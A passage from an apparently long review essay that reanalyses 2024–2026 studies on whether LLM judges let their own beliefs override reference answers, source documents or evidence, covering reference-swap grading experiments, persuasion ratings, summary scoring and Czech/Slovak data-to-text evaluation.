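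The nearest modern equivalent for fact-checking is *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, in which Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models. They asked each model repeatedly, without evidence, whether a claim was true, and treated the model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. They then supplied accurate evidence for the claims the model had got wrong and counted how often it switched to the right verdict.

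On older claims from existing fact-checking collections, all seven models switched less often when they had been confident. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% of its confident errors and 67% of its uncertain ones, and GPT-4o-mini corrected 25% and 58%. For Mistral-7B the difference was tiny (26% and 27%). These results roughly fit the idea that belief affects verdicts, since firmer beliefs should be harder to shift. However, claims that a model gets confidently wrong may also be harder to check from the evidence, and some of the groups were small. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was uncertain and wrong on only about 3% of claims.

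The pattern was less consistent on claims about events after the models' training ended, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B switched more often when they had been confident. Llama-3-8B corrected 31% of its confident errors on the older claims and 95% on the recent ones. One explanation is that the model changes its answer more easily when it has no stored knowledge of the subject, even if it answers consistently. However, all the recent claims were true, so a tendency to say "true" whenever shown a document could produce the same result. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's Phi-4, by contrast, corrected fewer errors about recent events than about older ones.

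Larger models seem to do better. In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-weight model corrected its errors much more often than the smaller ones did. This result is encouraging for people who use large models as judges, but it doesn't come from a random-premise test of a current model, which would take little compute to run.

### Rating persuasion instead of truth

All of these judges had a task where the user wants to know what is true, or something close to that. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs also affect a verdict that should not depend on them. They asked 15 models to rate how persuasive an argument was on a scale from 1 to 7, and in some prompts they told the models to judge only the rhetoric. The full dataset has 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, which are matters of opinion, misinformation, or harmful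 statements such as stereotypes.

The simplest comparison is between a bare assertion and its negation. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 6 out of 7. The reason it gave for the higher score was the sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", but neither sentence contains any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. For the harmful claims, models scored the negated version higher by an average of 0.8 points (Qwen3-4B) to about 2.6 points (Aya-Expanse-8B). The average gap was 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The largest gap in any condition was 3.4.

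Zahraei and colleagues examined the models' written explanations for scoring a bare assertion 5 or higher. In 88% of these cases, the model acknowledged that the assertion had no evidence but still rated it highly, often because it was generally accepted as true. The model invented a specific study in only 1% of cases. So these models could usually tell that the argument was weak, but gave it credit for being right.

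They also followed one model, Tulu 3, through its training. The gap on misinformation was 2.4 points after the model learned from example answers, and 3.3 after a further stage that trained it to prefer some answers to others. McKenna and colleagues found their bias in models with no such training. The two results are compatible, since a model could acquire the beliefs in pretraining and become more likely to reward them after later training.

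The human ratings and an experiment with an invented person both count against the objection that a judge is right to rate true statements higher because they really are more persuasive. The researchers trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising a fictional Dr. Soriel Anvik and another on 836 documents criticizing him. Since there are no facts about Anvik, any change in a model's ratings must come from the training.

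After training on the favourable documents, the model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on the critical documents had the reverse effect. These are extreme examples, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points. Single ratings were also erratic. Before the critical training, the model had given "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" a 7, though that sentence is as empty as the one calling him smart. The averages are still good evidence that belief causes the change, especially because the two kinds of training moved the ratings in opposite directions, which general damage from extra training wouldn't do.

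It is less clear how much this matters for factual verdicts. "Persuasive" is vague, and a model may take it to mean "likely to convince a well-informed reader", for whom truth would matter. Whether a document supports a claim is a less ambiguous question, so a judge's beliefs might affect its ratings of persuasiveness but not its verdicts on support.

Zahraei and colleagues also tested fact-checking by giving seven models an authoritative document that supported a claim they disbelieved. On misinformation, belief overrode the document 90% of the time for Gemma-2-9B, 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for OLMo-3-7B. This is a serious problem for at least some judges, but the persuasion scores wouldn't have predicted which ones, since Gemma and OLMo had almost identical persuasion gaps on the harmful claims (1.86 and 1.83 points). Developers also train models to avoid endorsing misinformation and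 stereotypes, so a model may reject such a claim out of caution as well as disbelief. Neutral claims about dates and places, which make up much of ordinary fact-checking, would better isolate the effect of belief.

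## Experiments that swap the reference answer

Lee and colleagues ran a test on neutral facts of this kind in January 2026. They created the conflict themselves, by replacing the reference answer with a false one and asking the judge to grade against it, instead of sorting existing claims by what the judge believed.

### The design

The questions came from four public sets. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google, SciQ contains science exam questions, PopQA covers people and things of varying fame, and FreshQA covers facts that change at different speeds. The researchers sampled 1,000 questions from each of the first three and used 452 from FreshQA.

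Each question had an original reference, rₒ, and a false replacement, rₛ. GPT-4o wrote a candidate answer to match each, cₒ and cₛ. For a question about the number of University of California campuses, cₒ says there are 10 and cₛ says there are 126. Of the four possible pairings, the right verdict is "correct" for the two in which the candidate matches the reference, (rₒ, cₒ) and (rₛ, cₛ), and "incorrect" for the other two. The task is very easy, since a program that searched for the reference inside the candidate would get most of the verdicts right.

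The main score is the drop in accuracy when the reference changes:

gap = ½[acc(rₒ, cₒ) + acc(rₒ, cₛ)] − ½[acc(rₛ, cₒ) + acc(rₛ, cₛ)],

where acc is the percentage of right verdicts for a pairing.

In the basic version, which the paper calls a random or type-preserving swap, the false reference is the same type as the original, so a person replaces a person. A type-changing swap uses a reference of a different type. For Mowgli's main enemy, for example, the type-preserving swap gives "Bing Russell" and the type-changing swap gives "to preserve slavery". Other versions use famous or obscure people, the judge's own answer, or a plausible mistake as the false reference.

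The thirteen judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. Two of the Qwen models were reasoning versions, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. All thirteen judges used the SimpleQA grading prompt.

### Results with random swaps

Most of the judges were much less accurate with the swapped references. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the swapped ones, and Qwen-2.5-72B's fell from 92.7% to 35.1%. GPT-4.1 dropped from 97.8% to 56.7%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B from 92.2% to 44.2%.

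Two judges did much better. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2% on SciQ, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets.

The size of the gap also depends on the questions. GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points on SciQ, 37.3 on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA. One would expect roughly this order if the model's own beliefs caused the gap, since models know the school science in SciQ well and many of PopQA's subjects are obscure.

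### What a score of 50% means

The table shows what some simple grading policies would score, assuming that the judge believes the original answer and disbelieves the swapped one. Comparing these scores with GPT-4o's 49.8% shows that the model was neither guessing nor following its own beliefs half the time. All figures are percentages of right verdicts, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

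| Grading policy | Original reference, average | Swapped reference, original answer | Swapped reference, matching answer | Swapped reference, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the reference | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Uses only its own belief | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Accepts only answers that match the reference and are true | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
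| Accepts answers that match the reference or are true | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A judge that graded only by its own beliefs would score 0% under a swapped reference, because it would accept the true answer that the reference contradicts and reject the false one that the reference supports. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% without using any beliefs, and its gap would be zero. The gap therefore has to be read together with the accuracies it is calculated from.

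The last two policies also score 50%, but they make opposite mistakes. The paper's breakdown by pairing shows which kind each judge made. These are the SciQ results with randomly swapped references:

| Judge | Original answer (should be rejected) | Matching answer (should be accepted) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 14.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 83.9 | 14.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1 | 47.1 | 35.1 |
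| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 24.0 | 92.7 | 58.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 74.6 | 94.4 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 98.8 | 95.3 |

(For the two reasoning versions of Qwen, these averages differ from the paper's headline scores by about a point. Some cells for the original references also look like copying errors, so the headline scores are safer there.)

GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer when the reference was swapped. It accepted almost all correct answers when the reference was right, so harshness alone doesn't explain the rejections. It behaves as if an answer has to both match the reference and be true. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to "over-reliance on parametric knowledge", but this describes only half of what the judge does, because it still uses the reference.

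Some people deliberately ask for this policy. The grading prompt for maths answers in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) instructs the judge to decide whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". If the reference is wrong, no answer can meet both conditions.

Qwen-2.5-72B comes closer to grading by belief alone. It scores 35.1%, which is too low for any of the policies that score 50%. Under the original references it correctly rejected 85.5% of the false answers, but under the swapped references it rejected only 23.1% of the true ones. In both cases the answer doesn't match the reference. The main difference is that in the second case the judge presumably knows the answer is true.

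The small reasoning model makes the opposite mistake to GPT-4o. It usually accepts an answer that matches a false reference, but it also accepts a true answer that contradicts one. GPT-4o's mistake would make a system graded against a faulty answer key look worse than it should, while the small reasoning model's would hide the fault in the key.

### Is belief the cause?

Lee and colleagues ran three further tests to find out whether belief was responsible.

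One experiment used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. For example, when asked for a word that means separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the original reference was "separationism". With these references, the gap between original and swapped references nearly disappeared, so changing the reference does little harm if the judge agrees with the new one.

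The paper isn't entirely clear about which questions this test included. According to a note, the test counts those where the judge's answer differs from the original reference. That must be the intended rule, because otherwise there would be nothing to swap. But by this count, the small Qwen-2.5-7B's answers differ from the reference on 149 of the 1,000 PopQA questions, and GPT-5's differ on 204. Qwen-2.5-7B is very unlikely to answer questions about obscure people more accurately than GPT-5, so the researchers probably dropped some cases, perhaps those where a model gave no usable answer.

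The result is also a little weaker than it looks. In this test the judge disagrees with the *original* reference, so a judge that graded only by its own beliefs would get everything wrong before the swap and everything right after it, a gap of −100 points. A gap near zero means the judges were about equally accurate whether or not they agreed with the reference. Apparently, disagreeing with the reference isn't enough to make a judge override it. The judge may need to be confident that the reference is wrong.

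The other two tests fit this idea. When the researchers swapped in a famous person, the gap was larger than when they swapped in an obscure one. A judge knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to be sure he didn't play the Elephant Man. It probably knows nothing about Jeong Ji-u, whom another false reference names as the father of the Malaysian politician Ramkarpal Singh, so it has less reason to object. (This result comes almost entirely from the other three sets, since only four SciQ questions were suitable.)

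The gap was also smaller for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, averaged over all thirteen judges. Models probably have weaker beliefs about facts that keep changing. In earlier work on question answering, models followed outside evidence more when their own prior was weak, according to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026). However, FreshQA has only 452 questions, about 150 per group on average, and the groups may differ in other ways.

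Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, ran a similar swap on a task where a judge can have few beliefs about the answer. Four judges checked the values that an AI agent fills in when it uses another program, such as the ID number of a rental car. The researchers gave the judges a written reference with the correct value, then changed only that value to a wrong one.

On two of the three test sets, acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points, depending on the judge, and acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57. On the third set, where the researchers made the wrong values by mechanically altering correct ones, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points. The judges had accepted few of these altered values in the first place, which suggests that the values looked wrong. Ma and colleagues used different judges and a different task, so their effect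 sizes aren't comparable with those in Lee and colleagues, but judges do seem to follow a false reference fairly readily when they have no strong reason to doubt it.

### Why absurd references did more harm

Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 write false references that a person might plausibly give by mistake, and compared them with the random ones. GPT-4o, the judge, had more trouble with the random references, even though their errors were more obvious. The table shows how often it accepted an answer that matched the false reference, which it should have done every time.

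| Question set | Plausible swap | Random swap | Type-changing swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 71.2% | 26.8% | 5.7% |
| SciQ | 60.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| PopQA | 74.4% | 43.3% | 11.5% |
| FreshQA | 79.9% | 34.6% | 10.6% |

The simplest explanation is that the judge is more certain that an absurd reference is false. A model may not remember who held an office in a given year, but it can be sure that Mowgli's enemy wasn't Bing Russell.

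Research on question answering supports this. *MillStone* (2025) summarizes an earlier experiment, ConflictBank, in which false evidence that seemed reasonable confused models more than explicit factual errors did. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that models were most likely to follow misleading documents, and least likely to point out a conflict, on psychology questions. The paper attributes this to how plausible those documents were. Accepting a plausible falsehood counts as a mistake in these experiments, but a judge that accepts one as its reference answer is following instructions.

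Another possible reason is that a judge takes an absurd reference for a data error and decides that the user wouldn't want it enforced. It may also reject the candidate as nonsense. "Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is the concept of preserving slavery" is a poor answer whatever the reference says, and a judge that always rejected such sentences would have a gap of 50 points without weighing the reference against its knowledge of the book. The type-changing results are therefore weak evidence of belief overriding a reference.

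Plausible swaps are better evidence because this explanation mostly doesn't apply to them. GPT-4o's average accuracy on SciQ was about 77% with plausible swaps and 99% with the original references. The 22-point gap is less than half the headline figure but still large for such an easy task.

### Does a more capable judge solve the problem?

Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong judges often fail and that the problem persists across model sizes. Their results on SciQ with random swaps support the claim about size. The three Qwen-2.5 models got worse as they got bigger, scoring 57.2% with 7 billion weights, 45.7% with 32 billion and 35.1% with 72 billion. Llama-3.1 improved from 44.2% with 8 billion weights to 56.5% with 70 billion, but the newer Llama-3.3-70B scored only about 36%.

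Size isn't the same as capability, though, and GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B don't fit the broader conclusion. GPT-5 was nearly perfect on this test, and the Qwen model scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for its ordinary version. The gain from reasoning was smaller for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, which went from 54.7% to 59.4%. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning usually made it worse, so the benefit probably comes from how developers train reasoning models, not from the written reasoning itself.

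Type-changing swaps reduced even GPT-5's accuracy, from about 89% to 77% on NQ-Open. It still accepted 95.8% of the answers that matched the nonsense reference, but it marked only 58.5% of the true answers "incorrect".

Some of those errors may come from the grading prompt, which reserves "not attempted" for answers that lack the reference's information without contradicting it. If the reference answer to a question about Mowgli's enemy is "to preserve slavery", the answer "Shere Khan" arguably counts as "not attempted". GPT-5 also failed to mark 21% of the nonsense answers "incorrect" when the reference was true, and its own belief about the right answer can't easily explain those errors.

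So for ordinary swaps, the claim that capability doesn't help looks wrong, or at least out of date. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and many current judges are newer reasoning models, including the version of GPT-5.6 that grades answers in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*. These newer models are unlikely to have gaps like GPT-4o's. But the experiment includes only three reasoning models alongside the older kind of model, and one of the three did poorly, so anyone using a small or cheap judge should still check it for this gap. The best models also don't necessarily defer to the text they receive. In the question-answering tests in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, the GPT and Claude models kept to their own knowledge more often than the others did.

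### Are the references too unnatural?

Lee and colleagues defend their implausible references by arguing that a controlled conflict requires artificial swaps, and that a judge should follow the reference anyway. The second point would be more convincing if their grading prompt had included that instruction. When they did add an explicit instruction to use only the reference, GPT-4o's gap shrank but didn't disappear.

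The problem seems to be uncommon with real references, judging by some of the paper's own numbers. Llama-3.1-8B's unaided answer disagreed with the original reference on 453 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions. Yet the model accepted 99.3% of the candidate answers that matched the original references, so it rejected about seven. Even if all seven were among the 453, it followed the reference in more than 98% of the cases where its own answer differed.

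The result is similar when references are newer than the judge. Lee and colleagues used the August 2025 version of FreshQA, and Meta released Llama-3.1 in July 2024, so some of the references must postdate the model's training. Llama-3.1-8B's own answers differed from 241 of the 452 references, but it accepted 98.7% of the answers that matched the references. Some of the differences may have been in wording, or may have come from weak guesses. Still, this is decent evidence that judges rarely reject an answer just because the reference is newer than their training.

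Judges can also override real references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a manual check of 30 verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which the reference took to be about the cast of the 2003 film. The candidate took it to be about the characters and said that they have no names. The judge ignored the reference and accepted the candidate's answer based on its own knowledge, which seems quite reasonable. This check is too small to show how common such overrides are, since one error in 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 17%.

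Judges can also follow a real reference too closely. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators found factually correct but a dataset had marked incorrect based on its references. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a sample of 624 answers, grading by the reference wrongly failed 66 and wrongly passed 5, mostly because the references were incomplete.

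## Experiments with documents that contradict the judge

A reference answer is usually a few words long, while a source document may be pages long and give reasons for its claims. A judge might treat the two differently, and Lee and colleagues caution that their results don't show that judges of summaries or fact-checks fail in the same way. In three other studies, researchers altered the source text instead of the reference, with results ranging from large losses of accuracy to almost no effect.

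### Scoring summaries of altered articles

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) compared six automatic ways of scoring whether a summary is consistent with its source. Asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a score performed best in most of the tests. For example, adding the empty phrase "the document discusses" to a summary raised the scores from several small specialized checkers but barely affected GPT-4o-mini's.

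They then tested whether GPT-4o-mini was using the source. They took facts from ConflictBank, a dataset based on Wikipedia that pairs each fact with a false version and an article altered to support that version. Combining two articles with two summaries gives four conditions, shown here with an invented example about the capital of France.

| Condition | Article gives | Summary gives | Does the article support the summary? | Judge's likely belief about the summary |
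|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Paris | Paris | Yes | True |
| b | Néma | Néma | Yes | False |
| c | Paris | Néma | No | False |
| d | Néma | Paris | No | True |

A judge that relied only on the article would score (a) and (b) equally high, and (c) and (d) equally low. The gap between supported and unsupported summaries would be the same for original articles (a − c) as for altered ones (b − d). GPT-4o-mini's gap was smaller for the altered articles (p < 0.001).

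The amount by which the gap shrinks can be rearranged:

(a − c) − (b − d) = (a − b) + (d − c).

The first term on the right is how much lower a supported summary scores when the judge disbelieves it. The second is how much higher an unsupported summary scores when the judge believes it. These terms are the score equivalents of the false-rejection and false-acceptance gaps. Ramprasad and Wallace tested only their sum, so their result is evidence that scores favour summaries the judge believes, but not of which error is responsible.

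A low p-value also doesn't show that the effect is large, because a tiny difference can produce one in a large dataset. How often the judge preferred the wrong summary is more informative. GPT-4o-mini gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and in 3.1% with the altered ones. That is about 15 times as often, but only about three more cases in every hundred. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that GPT models "often default to their parametric knowledge" when a source contradicts it, which seems too strong for these numbers.

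On the other hand, the 3.1% may understate the practical harm, since many users turn scores into a pass or a fail. Suppose a judge gives 90 out of 100 to supported summaries that agree with its own knowledge, 70 to supported summaries that contradict its knowledge, and 30 or less to unsupported summaries. It would rank every pair of supported and unsupported summaries correctly, but with a pass mark of 80 it would fail every supported summary that contradicts its knowledge.

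The researchers chose Wikipedia because models know it well, but they didn't check what GPT-4o-mini believed about each fact. It probably had no firm belief about some of them, in which case the effect on claims it disbelieved would be larger than the average. The measured effect could also be too large. If an altered article still contained traces of the original fact, it would partly support the true summary, which would then deserve a higher score.

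### Plausible and implausible passages

Ramprasad and Wallace didn't vary how believable the altered articles were, but Sun, Bai and Dredze varied believability in tests where models answered questions. For each question on which a model had a consistent belief, they prepared three kinds of passage. The first agreed with the belief, the second was a real passage that gave a different answer, and the third was a real passage that GPT-4o had edited to conflict with common knowledge or basic logic.

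The researchers gave GPT-4o an example about the Whitehead torpedo to show what they wanted. The real passages say that the US Navy started using the torpedo in 1892 or 1894. The implausible one gives the year as 1752 and says that the design came from the French Navy, which supplied several weapons during the war of independence. That war began in 1775. The researchers then kept each question only if two models answered it correctly from its passage.

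The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly under two opposite instructions. The correct answer was the one in the passage when the model was told to use only the passage, and the one the model believed when it was told to ignore the passage.

| Model | Use only the passage: agrees with belief | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict | Ignore the passage: agrees with belief | Plausible conflict | Implausible conflict |
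|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

GPT-5.2, the only recent commercial model in the study, lost about 31 points when it had to rely on an implausible passage instead of one it agreed with. Qwen2.5-14B lost 46 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 36, so GPT-5.2's loss was not the largest, although the researchers describe it that way despite their own figures. The loss is a serious weakness, but it isn't evidence that newer models are worse than older ones.

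Some of each loss may come from the model's belief no longer helping, rather than from the belief interfering. When a passage agrees with the belief, the model can misread the passage and still give the right answer from memory, but the same misreading produces an error when the passage contradicts the belief.

The effect of plausibility was clearest when models had to ignore the passage. All six models in the study did better with an implausible passage than with a plausible one. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its own knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. Believable falsehoods apparently override a model's own knowledge more easily than absurd ones do. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that judges followed plausible false references more readily than random ones.

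That explanation is incomplete, because it implies that models told to follow a passage should do better when the passage is plausible. The two Qwen models did, but Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B did better with implausible passages. Mistral-7B's results are also unstable. In a follow-up that varied how forcefully the instruction was worded, it scored 44–46% with agreeing passages and 54–58% with plausible contradictions, the reverse of the main result. I would therefore be wary of any general rule about plausibility that relies on this model.

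Models relied more on a passage when it included an explanation. The researchers had GPT-4o extend the plausible passages with reasons why their answers were correct. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy then rose from 70.2% to 85.5% when it had to follow the passage, and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% when it had to ignore the passage. Repeating the passage also made models rely on it more. A long document that gives reasons for its claims may therefore override a judge's belief more easily than a bare reference answer does.

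The models' beliefs did not visibly lower their scores when they only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question. All five open models scored higher with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with their beliefs. They could evidently find the relevant sentence, so their lower scores on the multiple-choice test don't come from failing to locate the answer.

### GPT-4o as a grader

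Sun and colleagues also ran a small test of GPT-4o as a grader. It graded 50 written answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and two people graded the same answers. GPT-4o's prompt included the question, the reference answer and the answer to grade, but not the passage. It also included an instruction not to check facts or rely on world knowledge.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

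κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the proportion of answers on which two graders agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o's average kappa with the two people was 0.79, while theirs with each other was 0.90.

This is a difference of only a few answers. If chance agreement were 40%, for example, the two kappas would mean agreement on about 87% and 94% of the answers, a gap of roughly three answers out of 50. On the same assumption, the 95% interval around 0.79 runs from about 0.64 to 0.94, which includes 0.90. Fifty answers are too few to establish the researchers' claim that GPT-4o's agreement is significantly lower. The researchers had also tried several grading prompts and kept the one that agreed best with people, so 0.79 may be slightly too high.

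Not every disagreement with the reference comes from the judge's beliefs. The researchers read the disputed cases and reproduce one, the toothache answer that recommended motor oil. GPT-4o acknowledged that the answer said most tooth pain can be treated at home, which matched the reference. It still failed the answer, although the prompt allowed made-up details as long as the main answer was right. GPT-4o clearly overrode its reference here, but the cause may be training to avoid endorsing harmful advice. It might have passed an answer with a harmless error, such as a wrong date.

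Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may make this bias worse, but their study didn't use any newer model as a judge. They infer the risk from question answering, where GPT-5.2 had the most beliefs that passed their filter and lost the most accuracy when told to ignore a passage. The error in that task was following the text too readily, and a judge with the same tendency would stick to its document or reference, as its users want. GPT-5.2's 31-point loss is more relevant, because there the model departed from a text it should have followed. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points when Lee and colleagues swapped references, so a weakness in answering questions doesn't necessarily carry over to grading.

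### Sentences written from false data

In September 2026, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues reported a much smaller effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They mainly studied models as writers, but also compared the judges that scored the writing with human annotators.

Nine open models with 1.7 to 122 billion weights turned short lists of facts into sentences. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Havlíčkův Brod | riverFlowingThrough | Hrubý Jeseník", which is false because Hrubý Jeseník is a mountain range. The true facts came from questions that native speakers had written about Czech and Slovak topics. The researchers made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language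 with about 25,000 speakers.

Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the listed facts. On the 912 sets of facts that had true, fictional and counterfactual versions, the average ratings were 4.49, 4.46 and 4.44, respectively. Before rounding, the average was 0.030 points lower for fictional facts than for true ones, and 0.049 points lower for counterfactual facts.

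The average penalty of 0.049 points is small, but it could come from rare, serious failures, such as one sentence in about 80 dropping from 5 to 1. Some failures of this kind did occur. When the facts dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year, despite an instruction to keep all dates exactly as given.

In many other cases, the writer probably didn't know that the facts were false. The researchers asked each model to classify the facts as true, counterfactual or fictional. The best model was right 54% of the time, and the smallest ones did barely better than guessing, which would give about 33%. The scores were low partly because the researchers deliberately chose local topics, which models know less about.

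Sorting the sentences by what the writer believed doesn't show a consistent effect either. Large models averaged 4.94 on facts they considered true and 4.92 on facts they considered counterfactual, while medium-sized models scored slightly higher on the counterfactual ones (4.80 against 4.72). Small models averaged lower on counterfactual facts (3.44 against 3.88), but two of the three individually scored higher on them. The small-model average probably reflects how often each model used each label more than it reflects any effect of belief.

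### Did the judges mark down what they disbelieved?

Kimi was instructed to treat every listed fact as true and never to penalize implausibility. One of the worked examples in its prompt gives full marks to a sentence in which a national park is named "the main railway station building in Prague".

The researchers scored 648 of the sentences themselves. Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts, 0.25 for fictional ones and 0.16 for counterfactual ones. Relative to the human scores, Kimi therefore overrated true facts by 0.19 points more than counterfactual ones, nearly four times the 0.049-point penalty. Some or all of that penalty could come from the judge instead of the writers. But the 0.19 can't simply be subtracted from the penalty, because the researchers chose a sample with more low-scoring sentences than usual.

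Favouring true content looks like a belief bias, but another check suggests otherwise. The researchers asked Kimi and a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to classify 540 of the sentences as true, counterfactual or fictional, then compared each judge's ordinary scores with the human scores.

| Judge | Judge's own classification | Judge's average score | Human average score |
|---|---|---|---|
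| Kimi K3 | True | 4.38 | 4.33 |
| Kimi K3 | Counterfactual | 4.05 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | True | 3.79 | 3.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Counterfactual | 3.69 | 3.94 |

Kimi gave lower scores to sentences it considered counterfactual, but human annotators marked the same sentences down even more, so the sentences were probably worse. If disbelief had caused Kimi's preference for true content, Kimi should have marked them down more than the annotators did. DeepSeek gave lower scores than the annotators throughout, by 0.20 points on sentences it considered true and 0.25 on those it considered counterfactual, so it didn't penalize the second group noticeably more than they did either.

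However, these classifications are a weak measure of belief. Kimi classified 44% of the sentences based on true facts as counterfactual, and DeepSeek classified 45% of the counterfactual ones as true. The check also provides little evidence about judges with ordinary prompts, which rarely include such detailed warnings against penalizing implausible content.

The choice of judge had a much larger effect on the results. With DeepSeek as the judge, the counterfactual penalty was 0.177 points, more than three times the penalty with Kimi on the same sentences. For the large writers, DeepSeek flagged made-up information in 10.7% of sentences when the writer considered the facts counterfactual and 3.2% when it considered them true. The corresponding figures for Kimi were 0.7% and 0.6%. Kimi's figures are probably more accurate, because its judgements agreed much better with people's on 108 sentences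 that were not used to tune the prompt (a weighted kappa of 0.71, against 0.35 for DeepSeek).

DeepSeek may have been treating strange content as a mistake. When the researchers told it which kind of facts each sentence contained, its scores rose by 0.25 points for counterfactual sentences and stayed about the same for true ones. But its agreement with people fell, so it seems to have become more lenient without becoming more accurate. A researcher who used only DeepSeek as the judge could easily have attributed to the writers a bias that came largely from DeepSeek.

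Kochelka and colleagues note several limits. Only one person's label counted for each sentence, none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian, and the writers ran with little or no reasoning. Both judges also gave 70% of the sentences the top score, which left little room for a difference to appear.

### Why the results differ

Differences in task probably explain much of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues found that conflict did no harm when models copied a sentence, but caused large losses when the same models chose between answers. Writing a sentence from a list of facts is close to copying, while a multiple-choice question includes the answer the model already believes among the options. Scoring a summary is somewhere in between.

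GPT-4o-mini's behaviour also changes a lot with the task. When scoring summaries, it preferred the true but unsupported one only 3.1% of the time. In fact-checking tests by Sun, Shang and colleagues, which asked whether a claim was true, it kept 40% of its confident, correct verdicts after reading evidence altered to contradict them. It was right to keep those verdicts, so the 40% doesn't measure bias. The difference between the two results does show that the model's use of memory in one task doesn't reliably predict its use in another.

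The strength of the conflict between the document and the model's beliefs matters too. Sun, Bai and Dredze kept only questions on which a model had a consistent belief, and contradicted some of those beliefs with absurd passages. Ramprasad and Wallace used Wikipedia facts that GPT-4o-mini probably knew, while Kochelka and colleagues used local facts that the models often couldn't tell from false ones. Absurdity alone doesn't seem to produce a large penalty, since random swaps created many absurd statements in the Czech and Slovak data and the penalty was still tiny.

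Differences between models are harder to separate from differences between the studies, because no judge appears in more than one of the three. The differences between models could be large, since DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% of its confident, correct verdicts and Llama-3-8B kept 30% when both were given the same kind of altered evidence as GPT-4o-mini.

The task is the best supported of these explanations, because Sun, Bai and Dredze varied it while keeping the models and passages the same. None of the three studies varied the plausibility of the source document when a model judged whether the document supported a claim. Testing this would be useful, particularly with plausible conflicts, because a real document is more likely to contradict a judge with a corrected date or a newer figure than with something as implausible as a torpedo from 1752.

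## Experiments that remove or replace the evidence

Experimenters can also remove evidence from a document. If nothing left in the text settles the claim, the only right verdict is "not enough information", whatever the judge believes. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed small parts of the evidence, such as a date, and asked people whether the missing part mattered. The fact-checking models of the time detected a missing date in 63% of cases, but a missing adverbial modifier in only 21%.

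In the test by Deng and colleagues, the researchers delete whole sentences, and the judge's own citations determine which ones.

### Deleting what the judge cites

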